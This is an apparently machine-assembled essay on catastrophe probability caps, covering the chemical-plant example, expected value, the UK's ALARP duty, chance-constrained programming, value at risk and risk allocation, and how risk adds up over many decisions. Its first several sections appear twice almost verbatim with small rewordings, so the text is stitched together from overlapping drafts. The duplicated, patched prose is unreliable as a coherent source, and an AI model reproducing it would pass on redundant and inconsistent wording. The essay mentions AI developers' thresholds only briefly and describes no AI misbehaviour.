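# Using up the allowed risk: catastrophe probability caps and the "as low as reasonably practicable" duty

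## Probability caps, tolerable risk and the duty to go lower

A probability cap sets the highest probability of catastrophe a decision-maker may accept, per year or per decision. Mathematicians usually write this number as ε. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Developers of advanced AI have also published thresholds, but most are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards and stand in for a level of risk.

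A cap rules out every option above the number. It gives no reason to prefer one option to another below it.

Suppose a company must choose between two designs for a chemical plant, and the regulator's only rule is that the probability of a catastrophic explosion must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. (All the figures here are invented.) Engineers estimate the risk at 9 in 100,000 a year for design A, which is 90% of the cap, and 1 in 100,000 for design B, which is 10% of the cap, so both designs are allowed. Design A would earn £101 million a year and design B £100 million. If the company cares only about making as much profit as it can within the cap, it will build A, exposing the neighbours to nine times the risk of B in order to earn 1% more.

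Everyone in this example followed the rules and did the arithmetic correctly. The company chose the most profitable option it was allowed, and under the rule a risk of 9 in 100,000 is as good as 1 in 100,000.

The engineers' figures describe residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Ziosi and colleagues contrast it with inherent risk, the risk before anyone adds safeguards. A cap on residual risk doesn't stop a company from trading better safeguards for more output. Suppose a better relief valve cuts the risk of design A from 9 in 100,000 to 3. The company can then run the plant harder and earn more until the risk is back at 9, which keeps it within the cap throughout but leaves the neighbours no safer than before.

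### Why people want a cap

Calculating expected value is roughly like putting a price on the explosion and entering it in the accounts. The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Moving from design B to design A adds 8 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an explosion. If an explosion would do £5 billion of damage, the added expected loss is £400,000 a year, which is less than the extra £1 million of yearly profit, so design A has the higher expected value. If an explosion would do £20 billion of damage, the added expected loss is £1.6 million a year, and design B has the higher expected value. The two designs have equal expected value if an explosion would do £12.5 billion of damage.

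So in the £20 billion case, plain expected value is stricter than the cap, because a bare cap gives the explosion no weight when its probability is below the limit. The cap is the more cautious rule only when the probability is above the limit, though people tend to think of it as more cautious in general.

Still, there are decent reasons to be unhappy with expected value on its own. One is that large enough ordinary gains can outweigh any risk of catastrophe. If design A were profitable enough, maximizing expected value would permit a 1 in 10 or even a 1 in 2 chance of an explosion. Many people think that some risks are unacceptable however large the profit.

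Expected value also doesn't allow for special caution about large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first gamble and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who counts deaths equally and goes by expected value has to take the second. By this standard, a person who prefers the first because it can never kill fifty people at once is making an error, which seems a harsh judgment of a fairly common kind of prudence.

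The third reason is practical, since a cap requires an estimate of a disaster's probability but not its cost. *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (Tong, Subramanyam and Rao, 2020) points out that the cost of rare disasters, such as cascading blackouts and market crashes, is often difficult or even impossible to estimate. I would not rely too heavily on this advantage, because the probabilities of rare events are hard to estimate too.

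## Probability caps, tolerable risk and the duty to go lower

A probability cap sets the highest probability of catastrophe a decision-maker may accept, per year or per decision. Mathematicians usually write it as ε. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Developers of advanced AI have also published thresholds, but most of these are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards and stand in for a level of risk.

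A cap rules out every option above the number. It gives no reason to prefer one option to another below it.

Suppose a company must choose between two designs for a chemical plant, and the regulator's only rule is a cap on the probability of a catastrophic explosion of 10 in 100,000 a year. (All the figures are invented.) Engineers estimate the risk at 9 in 100,000 a year for design A and 1 in 100,000 for design B. Design A would earn £101 million a year and design B £100 million. Both designs meet the cap, so a company that cares only about profit and obeying the cap will build A, which earns 1% more than B but exposes the neighbours to nine times the risk.

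Nobody broke a rule or miscalculated. The company chose the most profitable option allowed, and under the rule a risk of 9 in 100,000 is just as acceptable as a risk of 1 in 100,000.

The engineers' figures describe residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. (Ziosi and colleagues contrast it with inherent risk, the level before anyone adds safeguards.) Capping residual risk has the side effect of letting a company use a safety improvement to raise output instead of lowering risk. Suppose a better relief valve cuts the risk of design A from 9 in 100,000 to 3. The company can then run the plant harder and earn more until the risk climbs back to 9, leaving the neighbours no safer than before, without ever exceeding the cap.

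### Why people want a cap

Calculating expected value is roughly a way to put a price on the explosion and enter it in the accounts. The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Moving from design B to design A adds 8 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an explosion. If an explosion would do £5 billion of damage, the added expected loss is £400,000 a year, which is less than the extra £1 million of profit. If the damage would be £20 billion, the added expected loss is £1.6 million a year, so design B has the higher expected value. The two designs break even at £12.5 billion of damage.

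So in the £20 billion case, plain expected value is stricter than the cap, because a bare cap gives the explosion no weight when its probability is below the limit. A cap is the more cautious rule only above the limit, though people tend to think of it as more cautious in general.

Still, there are decent reasons not to rely on expected value alone. One is that large enough ordinary gains can outweigh any risk of catastrophe. If design A is profitable enough, the calculation will favour it even at a 1 in 10 chance of an explosion, or 1 in 2. Many people think that some risks should be ruled out however profitable they are.

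Expected value also leaves no room for special caution about large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first gamble and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who counts deaths equally and goes by expected value has to prefer the second. By this standard, a person who prefers the first because it can never kill fifty people at once is making an error, which seems a harsh judgment on a fairly common kind of prudence.

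A probability cap also has a practical advantage, because an engineer can apply it without estimating what a disaster would cost. In *Optimization under rare chance constraints*, Tong, Subramanyam and Rao (2020) point out that this cost is often difficult or even impossible to estimate for rare disasters such as cascading blackouts and market crashes. The advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because tiny probabilities are hard to estimate too. Tong and colleagues note that standard sampling methods can need a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, which becomes impractical when the cap ε is one in a million.

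An extreme alternative to these trade-offs is lexical priority, the view that no ordinary gain can ever justify a catastrophe. This view works tolerably well when outcomes are certain but fails badly when they are uncertain. Smith (2025) explains why in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. The natural way to include absolute priority in an expected-value calculation is to count the catastrophe as infinitely bad, and infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Smith imagines a doctor with three drugs, each of which will cure a patient who would otherwise die. The chance of a fatal reaction is 0.2 for the first drug, 0.01 for the second and 1 in 100 million for the third. The doctor should obviously use the third, but if death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity and the theory ranks them equally.

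Under absolute priority, designs A and B for the chemical plant would be equally terrible, and building no plant would be better than either. The same difficulty arises in AI safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers could argue that a system is safe, observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity of the risk look infinite.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) lays out the options for someone who believes in an absolute prohibition. If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of breaking it, nearly every action is wrong, because nearly every action carries some chance of a breach. A prohibition that applies only when the breach is certain would almost never apply, so there would be little point in having it. The remaining option is a compromise, a cap that sets the threshold somewhere between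 0 and 1.

Engineers also adopted probability caps, but for a different reason. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022) explain in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* that requiring a design to be safe in every possible outcome may make it far too conservative. The usual remedy is a chance constraint, which is a probability cap in mathematical form. For the plant, this means choosing the design x that maximises the benefit B(x), subject to p(x) ≤ ε, where p(x) is the probability of catastrophe under that design. Similarly, a power company might minimise the cost of generation while keeping the chance of failing to meet peak demand below a set level.

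Philosophers have had reservations about the compromise. Robert Nozick, whose discussion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thought a probability limit was hard to reconcile with a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights. If no harm is too small to count, it is unclear why a probability should be. This is a problem for a theory of rights, but less of one for a regulator who has to license some plants and refuse others. Huemer's objection, that two acts can each fall just under the threshold but together exceed it, is more troublesome in practice. A company that builds design A twice runs a risk of about 18 in 100,000 a year, well over the cap, though each plant passes by itself.

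Huemer's objection to the threshold view matters less here than the fact that his version still requires risks below the limit to be weighed. An act above the limit is forbidden whatever its benefits, and an act below it is acceptable only if its benefits are large enough. The chance constraint has no such second requirement. The probability p(x) appears only in the condition, not in the quantity the decision-maker is trying to maximise, so once a design has passed, its risk no longer affects the comparison. A cap can usefully rule out intolerable options while still leaving tolerable risks to be weighed against benefits. The company chooses design A because its cap is used without that weighing.

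### Risk-filling and two things that resemble it

Risk-filling means choosing an option at or near the cap because the decision-maker pays nothing for risk below it. It also requires that more risk bring more benefit, at least over the range the cap allows. An insurer could make the company pay for risk below the cap by charging a premium in proportion to the probability of an explosion. If the premium were high enough, the company would switch to design B, even with the cap unchanged.

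Even with both ingredients, the best option is not always at the limit. *Stochastic Programming with Probability* (2007) contains a small worked problem in which taking risk pays off on average. Once the required probability of success rises above 0.65, the best solution is one that is certain to succeed, so tightening the requirement further changes nothing. Sometimes no option near the limit is worth choosing. A bare cap therefore often, but not always, draws a maximiser up to the limit.

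People can also end up at the limit without weighing profit against safety, because they treat the limit as a goal. An engineering team told to get the risk below 1 in 10,000 might work until its estimate is 9 in 100,000 and then move on because the job feels finished, even if reducing the risk further would cost nothing. If design B in the example instead earned £1 million *more* than design A, a profit-maximising company that knew about both designs would switch to B at once. But a team that treats the limit as a goal may never find B, because it stopped looking when A passed.

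People can also adjust the estimate to get under the cap. Suppose an honest analysis of design A gives 2 in 10,000, twice the cap. The analysts then revise their assumptions, choosing a lower failure rate for the valves and a shorter list of things that could ignite the gas, until the estimate falls to 9 in 100,000. On paper this matches the design A described earlier, but the neighbours are living with a risk that the cap forbids. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related danger in AI regulation, where companies may game thresholds or definitions to fall into a category with lighter duties.

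A safety file may report a risk at 0.9 of the cap because a maximiser used up the allowed risk, because someone doctored the estimate, or because the team stopped looking for safer designs once it met the limit. A reader cannot tell which of these happened from a stack of reports bunched just under the limit alone, and each calls for a different remedy. Charging for risk below the cap changes what a maximiser does, but it may do very little about a doctored estimate, since the charge would rest on the same doctored number. The obvious thing to try there is an independent check of the analysis. A team that stops at the limit needs a reason to keep looking, and its manager might supply one just by asking which safer designs it considered and why it rejected them.

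### The UK's answer

British regulators also use a limit, but they can require a risk to be reduced further even when it is under that limit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a risk as unacceptable above an upper boundary and broadly acceptable below a lower one. Between the two, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with major accident hazards, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The dutyholder is the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the dutyholder is expected to adopt a further safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

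Suppose the plant's cap of 1 in 10,000 were the upper line, and both designs fell in the region below it. Design A would still meet the cap, but the company could no longer build it for that reason alone. It would have to show that giving up £1 million a year is grossly too much to pay for cutting the risk from 9 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. If an explosion would do £20 billion of damage, the company could not show this, because the safety gain would be worth £1.6 million a year, more than the cost. If the damage would be £5 billion, the gain would be worth £400,000 a year, and the cost would be two and a half times as large. Whether that counts as gross is a matter of judgement, and HSE acknowledges that no simple formula settles it.

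The duty does not require zero risk or endless increases in standards. HSE even accepts that a company that has followed a stricter standard may relax to one that inspectors already recognise as ALARP. A dutyholder can therefore stop at an accepted minimum, although that minimum depends on the cost of further safety measures as well as on a fixed probability.

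## Why a maximiser bound only by a cap uses all the allowed risk

The plant company had only two designs to choose from, and it stopped at 90% of the cap because neither design came closer. Most operators have more options. They can run a process faster or slower, keep more or less fuel on site, and inspect a valve every month or every year. Each way of running the process carries some yearly probability p of catastrophe. V(p) is the most benefit the operator can get at that probability. The operator then maximises V(p) subject to p ≤ ε.

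Suppose the operator is considering some p below ε. If V is higher a little further up, the operator can move there, gain some benefit and still meet the cap, so the original p was not the best choice. This rules out every p below ε at which V is still rising. Now assume diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of risk brings less benefit than the one before. If V is still rising at ε, it must have been rising at every lower p as well, and the only choice left is p = ε. (Without diminishing returns V might have an earlier and higher peak, and the operator would have to compare the two.)

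The argument requires only that the payoff keeps rising, however slowly, as the risk approaches the cap. A maximiser will take the last step up to the cap whether it gains £10 million or £10.

If the regulator raised ε slightly, the operator would use the new allowance too, and its benefit would grow by V′(ε), the slope of V at the cap, for each unit of extra probability. This slope is the shadow price of the cap, which measures how much a looser cap is worth to the operator. It is zero when the operator would have stayed below the limit anyway.

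### Heating oil and the price of an exception

This is a very simple case of chance-constrained programming, a way of planning under uncertainty that Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) traces the method to Standard Oil of New Jersey, which needed a schedule for making, storing and distributing heating oil when demand depended on the weather. The first model treated nature as an opponent in a game, but this implied a "clairvoyant malevolence" that did not seem to describe weather well. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but it had failed several times, and relieving those shortages took extraordinary measures outside its control. The modellers therefore wanted a way to write down a policy that would hold almost all the time.

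A probability constraint makes sense for heating oil. If the company runs short, somebody can usually send fuel from elsewhere, and the company can try again next winter. The constraint doesn't account for how bad the failures are, but that is more acceptable when people can recover from them.

Relaxing ε never worsens the best achievable result and can improve it. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, illustrate this by fitting a band around a curve through 2,000 data points. A narrower band gives sharper predictions, but a new point is more likely to fall outside it. With every point inside, the band is 6.08 units wide, and the guaranteed upper bound on the chance of missing a new point is 1.7%. Discarding ten points narrows the band to 4.32 and raises the bound to 3.1%. Going from 80 discarded points to 90 narrows the band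 only from 2.14 to 2.06, while the bound rises from 9.0% to 9.7%. Each extra percentage point of allowed risk therefore narrows the band by about 1.3 units at the start but only about 0.1 at the end. Someone who cared only about width would still keep discarding points until the bound reached ε.

In some settings, using the last part of the allowed risk adds little profit. *Optimization Under Rare Events* (Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart, 2024) studies how the highest possible profit shrinks as the allowed probability of a bad event, ε, gets very small. It distinguishes light-tailed risks, where extreme values become rare very quickly, from heavy-tailed ones, where they don't. For normally distributed quantities, which are light-tailed, profit falls roughly in proportion to 1/√log(1/ε). By that formula, tightening the cap from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 reduces profit by about 11%, though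 this figure is rough because the formula is exact only in the limit. A maximiser bound only by the looser cap would therefore run ten times the risk to earn about 12% more.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an operator faces a cap ε of 1 in 10,000 a year, and its benefit in £ million a year is

V(p) = 200√(p/ε).

These figures are invented, but benefit could plausibly grow with the square root of the probability of catastrophe. This happens if doubling the scale of an operation doubles the benefit and quadruples that probability.

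V rises all the way to the cap, so an operator that cares only about benefit and compliance will choose p = ε and take £200 million a year. The shadow price at the cap is £1 million a year for each additional one-in-a-million yearly probability of catastrophe.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion, which the operator leaves out of its calculation, perhaps because the loss would fall on other people. At the cap, the expected loss is 1/10,000 of £10 trillion, or £1,000 million a year. Subtracting this from the benefit of £200 million gives a net result of −£800 million. The operator has complied with the rule, but the result is worse than doing nothing, which has a net value of zero.

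An operator that counted the loss would maximise V(p) − pL, where L is the cost of a catastrophe. It would add risk until the extra benefit equalled the extra expected loss, where V′(p) = L. In £ million, V′(p) is 10,000/√p and L is 10 million, so √p is 1/1,000 and p is 1 in a million. At that level of risk, the benefit is £20 million a year, the expected loss is £10 million, and the net gain is £10 million.

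That is a hundredth of the risk the cap allows. Raising p from there to the cap adds £180 million of benefit and £990 million of expected loss. On these figures, every p above 4 in a million is worse than doing nothing, and most of the range the cap allows is above that level.

The answer changes if a catastrophe would cost £100 billion. The operator that counts the loss would then prefer a risk of 1 in 100, where the benefit is £2,000 million, the expected loss is £1,000 million and the net gain is £1,000 million. The cap forbids this, so its best permitted choice is to run the maximum allowed risk, for a benefit of £200 million, an expected loss of £10 million and a net gain of £190 million. The operator uses all the allowed risk because it has weighed the risk properly, and by expected value it is right to do so. An inspector who found it at the limit would be wrong to conclude that it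 didn't care about the neighbours.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Net gain at the cap (£ million a year) | Best p if there were no cap | Net gain at that p (£ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 billion | 190 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| £1 trillion | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| £10 trillion | −800 | 1 in a million | 10 |

The middle row marks the changeover, where a catastrophe costs £1 trillion and each one-in-a-million of probability adds £1 million of expected loss, which equals the shadow price of the cap. The cap-only maximiser makes the same choice as if it counted the catastrophe as a £1 trillion loss, whatever the real cost is. If the real cost is £10 trillion, the maximiser is in effect counting a tenth of the damage.

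A cap of 1 in a million would have led the cap-only operator to choose the right level of risk in the £10 trillion case. But to find that number, the regulator needs to know both the benefit curve and the cost of a catastrophe, and the cap was supposed to spare it from estimating that cost.

The number would also go out of date. Suppose a new process doubles the benefit at every level of risk. An operator that pays £1 million for each one-in-a-million of risk would now choose a risk of 4 in 10,000, while the cap-only operator would stay at 1 in 10,000. If the benefit halved instead, the paying operator would drop to a quarter of its old risk, and the cap-only operator would still stay at 1 in 10,000. So a cap protects better against a sudden rise in the rewards for risk, but it doesn't discourage risks that have become barely worth taking.

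*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, a critique in the journal *Management Science*, argues more broadly that chance-constrained programming is seriously deficient as a way of modelling practical decisions. It compares chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner pays for corrective action after things go wrong, and concludes that the two can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent. The distinction matters for the operator above because a cap of 1 in 10,000 and a charge based on £1 trillion lead to the same choice for one benefit curve, but to different choices as soon as the curve moves. The criticism has less force where nobody can name a credible price, and a recourse model is not much help when no corrective action would be possible.

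### When the operator stops short of the cap

An operator will stop below the cap if it already counts a large enough loss from a catastrophe. That loss must exceed the shadow price that would apply if the operator ignored it, which is £1 trillion in the example. The operator itself must bear or care about the loss, so a large estimate in someone else's report is not enough.

The planner can also choose the allowed probability instead of having it fixed in advance, as in Ishii, Nishida and Nanbu's *A Generalized Chance Constraint Programming Problem* (1978). If the planner's objective penalises lower reliability, the planner has a reason to stop before using all the risk a regulator would allow.

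A maximiser may also leave some of the allowed risk unused because extra risk stops being useful. A plant that already makes everything it can sell gains nothing by running hotter. If V levels off at a risk of 3 in 100,000, a cap of 1 in 10,000 has a shadow price of zero, so relaxing it would change nothing. This can happen without any concern for safety, and it may not last, because a new customer could make V rise with risk again.

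Options may also be discrete, as they were for the plant company, and may not fit the allowance exactly. Küçükyavuz and Jiang show that with a finite list of possible scenarios, the cap turns into a packing problem. The planner picks which scenarios to leave uncovered, and their probabilities must add up to no more than ε. In a nine-scenario problem from their survey, the rule allows a failure probability of up to 0.40. The cheapest plan that satisfies it fails with probability 0.34, and the next cheaper plan would fail with probability 0.54, so the planner leaves 0.06 of the allowance unused.

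Gaps between the available options do little to stop an operator from using all the allowed risk if it can mix those options. If the planner in that problem could choose at random between the two plans, using the riskier one 30% of the time, the overall failure probability would be exactly 0.40 and the average cost would fall. A company with many sites, or one that can switch between operating modes during the year, may be able to do something similar without choosing at random.

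Finally, the operator may leave a margin to avoid exceeding the cap by accident. Suppose an inspector's estimate is equally likely to land anywhere within 10% of the risk the operator aims for, and an estimate above the cap means closing for a year. Aiming exactly at the cap gives a 50% chance of losing £200 million of yearly benefit, an expected cost of £100 million. Aiming at about 91% of the cap removes the chance of closure and costs only about £9 million of benefit. The operator will accept that loss, but the size of the margin depends on the inspector's accuracy and the penalty for a breach. A more accurate inspector would let the operator move closer to the cap, so better measurement could raise the actual risk.

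### A cap takes no account of how bad the event is

So far we have assumed that the catastrophe has a fixed size. An operator that can change its size as well as its probability has another way to use a cap.

Suppose a company stores a toxic gas in ten small tanks, each with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of bursting. The chance that at least one bursts in a year is about 1 in 10,000, which is the most the cap allows. The company could put all the gas into one large tank. If the large tank is as reliable as a small one, the probability of a burst falls to a tenth of the cap, but a burst would release ten times as much gas, so the expected release is unchanged. If storing gas is profitable, the company can then build nine more large tanks, which brings the probability back up to the cap and makes the expected release ten times what it was at the start.

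Researchers in finance have studied this problem in more detail. Value at risk is the loss an investor has only a given probability of exceeding over a given period, for example 1% over a year. Limiting it amounts to a chance constraint, under which the investor's final wealth may fall below a set floor with at most that probability. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) work out how an investor would maximise her expected utility under such a limit. In their model, she can trade continuously and buy protection against any state of the economy.

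When the limit binds, the investor still invests for good times much as an unrestricted investor would. For moderately bad times, she buys just enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. For the worst times she buys none, and the total probability of these futures equals the probability of failure the limit allows. She leaves them unprotected because a pound that arrives in a depression costs more to secure than one that arrives in a mild downturn, while a shortfall in either counts as one failure under the limit. Her attitude to risk and her starting wealth don't affect which futures she leaves unprotected.

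She also has to pay for the protection against moderately bad times out of her budget, which leaves her less money in the other futures, including the worst ones. So her largest losses are bigger than they would be with no limit. She may even buy more shares than an unrestricted investor when the market has fallen and she is near the edge of the unprotected region, since a lucky recovery could still bring her back to the floor.

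Basak and Shapiro report that losses under the cap are often two to ten times as large as those under a limit on expected losses. Compared with those of an investor who has no limit, losses in the worst states are only 1% to 10% larger across the same cases. The first ratio also depends on how tight the expected-loss limit is. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and a 5% allowed probability, the ratio is 3.4 when that limit is 0.5% of starting wealth, and 1.3 when it is 2%. I think the comparison with the unlimited investor matters more here, because people adopt the cap to prevent large losses, and even a 1% increase is a change in the wrong direction.

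The result also depends on how prices move. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden jumps to the market and finds that they push the investor towards protecting the floor in every future, which reduces the problem. But an investor who ignores or underestimates the jumps fails to meet the limit.

Conditional value at risk deals with the size of losses more directly. It is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1 in 10,000. Blanchet and colleagues write it, for a loss X, as the smallest value over all thresholds τ of

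τ + E[max(X − τ, 0)]/ε.

The second term takes the expected loss beyond the threshold and spreads it over the worst fraction ε of cases.

If the operator with a cap of 1 in 10,000 is at that cap, and only the catastrophe counts as a loss, the worst 1 in 10,000 cases are all catastrophes. The conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in those cases, is then £10 trillion for the larger catastrophe and £100 billion for the smaller one, although the probability cap is the same for both. If the operator reduces the probability of the £10 trillion catastrophe to 1 in a million, catastrophes make up only 1% of the worst 1 in 10,000 cases, and the average loss falls to £100 billion.

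A limit of £100 billion on conditional value at risk would therefore allow a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the smaller catastrophe and 1 in a million for the larger. With these numbers, those are by coincidence the best permitted choices. If a catastrophe costs £1 trillion, the same limit allows a probability of only 1 in 100,000, which gives a net gain of about £53 million instead of the £100 million available at the cap.

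The operator would also take risk right up to this new limit. If its benefit is still rising when the average of its worst losses reaches £100 billion, it has no more reason to stop at £90 billion than the cap-only operator had to stop at a catastrophe probability of 9 in 100,000. Under conditional value at risk, a bigger catastrophe uses up more of the allowance, but the operator still faces no penalty for using the rest.

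It is always at least as strict as a probability cap with the same threshold and the same ε. The difference depends on how far losses exceed the threshold. Blanchet and colleagues find that for light-tailed risks the two rules allow almost the same profit when ε is very small, because a loss that passes the threshold usually passes it only slightly. For heavy-tailed risks, the stricter rule reduces profit by a constant factor, even as ε approaches zero. The extra strictness therefore matters most where the worst losses can be many times larger than the threshold. Nemirovski warns in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (2012) that these averages are also difficult to estimate by sampling when ε is tiny.

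## How the risk adds up over many decisions and faulty estimates

Huemer's objection, that two acts can each pass a cap but together exceed it, becomes more serious as the number of acts grows. If n decisions each carry a probability ε of catastrophe, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and every operator uses its whole allowance, a hundred decisions carry about a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe, and 10,000 decisions carry about a 63% chance.

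The totals also depend on whether the plants' risks are independent. With or without independence, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This is Boole's inequality, which *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses to divide up a risk limit. For 10,000 plants at the cap, that sum is 100%, so the inequality sets no useful limit. If all the plants shared one hidden flaw and could explode only together, the chance of any explosion would be just 1 in 10,000 a year, but it would mean 10,000 explosions at once. The expected number of explosions is one a year in every case. That average may be the figure to watch for disasters that people can recover from, but the chance of at least one matters more if a single catastrophe would be final.

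### What counts as one decision

A cap must apply to a unit, such as a firm, a product or a hazard, and the choice of unit can matter more than the number. Suppose an industry has 10 firms, each firm makes 20 products, and each product has 5 separate hazards. The regulator sets a cap of 1 in 10,000 a year, everyone uses all the risk it allows, and the hazards are independent.

| The cap applies to each | Number of allowances | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
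|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1 | 0.01% |
| Firm | 10 | 0.1% |
| Product | 200 | 2% |
| Hazard | 1,000 | 9.5% |

All four rules could be described as "no more than 1 in 10,000", yet the last permits almost a thousand times the risk of the first. Risk also adds up over time. A plant that runs at the cap for 50 years has about a 0.5% chance of exploding. The aviation limit of one in a billion is per flight-hour, so a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year at exactly that limit would have about a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure each year, and a fleet ten times as large would have nearly a 10% chance.

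In *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), Ono and Williams use the example of a racing car. A planner can limit the chance of hitting a wall at each instant, or limit the chance of a crash over the whole race. They note that the first problem is easier to solve, but the second is more natural for the car's operator. Regulators are similarly tempted to limit the risk of each product separately, because an inspector can check one product at a time without knowing what the rest of the industry is doing.

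A per-unit cap also rewards operators for splitting their operations. In the last section's example, an operator at the cap earned £200 million a year, and doubling the scale of the operation quadrupled the risk. If this operator replaces its plant with two independent plants of half the size, each runs a quarter of the old risk, so the total risk halves while the benefit stays at £200 million. But if each plant has its own cap, the operator can double the size of both, earn £400 million and run twice the original risk. With ten full-size plants, it would earn £2 billion at ten times the original risk. If a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion, the net result would fall from −£800 million a year to about −£8 billion, with every plant in compliance. The same thing can happen when a developer of AI models, for example, judges each release separately.

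When the harm itself accumulates, no cap on single steps is enough. Suppose a lake can absorb 100 kg of a chemical in a year, and two factories beside it each have an independent 50% chance of spilling 60 kg. Neither factory could exceed the limit alone, so each would meet a probability cap of zero, but there is a 25% chance that both spill and exceed it together. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, prove that this problem applies generally to sequences of decisions that draw on one budget, such as crew-hours or a lifetime dose. The expected total is the sum of the expected amounts at each stage, but the probability of exceeding the budget cannot be broken down by stage, so a planner has to assess each strategy as a whole. In their experiments, several strategies whose average use was within the budget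 had more than a 20% chance of exceeding it.

### Sharing one budget

The natural fix is to cap the total risk at δ and divide it among the decisions. If the shares δ₁, δ₂, … add up to no more than δ, Boole's inequality guarantees that the total risk stays within δ, even when the failures are related. Equal shares are simplest but wasteful, because a little extra risk brings much more benefit in some decisions than in others.

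*Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints on Probability of Failure* (Ono and Williams, 2008) presents a better way to divide the risk, called risk allocation. In its example, a driver wants the fastest lap with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Passing close to the wall saves a lot of time at a corner but almost none on a straight, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and uses the allowed risk at the corners.

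Their algorithm starts by giving every moment of the journey an equal share of the risk. It turns each share into a safety margin and plans the best path that respects all the margins. Where the path stays clear of the margin, the algorithm takes back some of that moment's unused risk. It divides this risk among the moments where the path touches the margin, then plans again. No round makes the plan worse, and the shares add up to the full cap after each round.

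Ono and Williams tested this in simulation on an underwater vehicle that maps the seabed. The vehicle does better the lower it travels, but currents can push it into the bottom, and the probability of that was capped at 5% for the whole mission. An older, very cautious method produced a plan that crashed less than 0.001% of the time and scored 99.3 for average height above the seabed (lower is better). Risk allocation produced a plan that crashed 3.7% of the time and scored 55.2. The vehicle therefore travelled 44% lower on average, with at least 3,700 times the risk of crashing. The algorithm had allocated the full 5%, but the plan's risk was 1.3 percentage points lower because Boole's inequality overstates the total when one bad drift breaches the limit at several moments in a row.

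Engineers count this as a success, and for a robot submarine it probably is. They measure a method's conservatism by the gap between the cap and the actual failure rate, and they try to make that gap small.

The same thing happens in the plant example. Suppose the operator owns a second plant that earns half as much as the first at every level of risk. With separate caps of 1 in 10,000, the plants earn £200 million and £100 million. If they share a budget of 2 in 10,000, the operator does best by running the first plant at 1.6 in 10,000 and the second at 0.4. The total benefit rises from £300 million to about £316 million, and an extra one-in-a-million of risk is now worth £0.79 million at either plant. The shared budget would also let the operator keep its £300 million and cut the total risk to 1.8 in 10,000, but an operator that only maximises benefit has no reason to do so.

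The neighbours of the first plant might object, since their risk has gone up by 60% to increase profit. A shared budget, like any probability cap, also doesn't account for the size of a failure, so the most risk will go wherever it is most profitable, even if failures there do the most harm. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) lets the user set separate budgets, which addresses this problem, perhaps intentionally. In its example, the passenger of a small automated aircraft accepts a 1% chance of missing the scenic detour or arriving late, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

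A planner that controls one vehicle also works with a known number of moments in the journey, but a regulator does not know how many plants companies will want to build over the next century. The regulator could give each applicant half of the remaining risk budget, so that the total never exceeds the cap however many apply. But with a cap of 1 in 10,000, the fourteenth applicant would get about 6 in a billion, which would be unfair to latecomers and probably impossible to verify.

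### Options that pass by mistake

All of this assumes that the operator knows the true risk, when in practice it has only an estimate.

Suppose an option has a true risk of 3 in 10,000, three times the cap. Estimates of this risk are as likely to be too high as too low, and the logarithm of the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of log 3, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between a third of the true risk and three times it. The option passes if its estimate is too low by a factor of 3 or more, which is one standard deviation and happens about 16% of the time. If a company commissions ten independent assessments of the option, or independently assesses ten variants of the design, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

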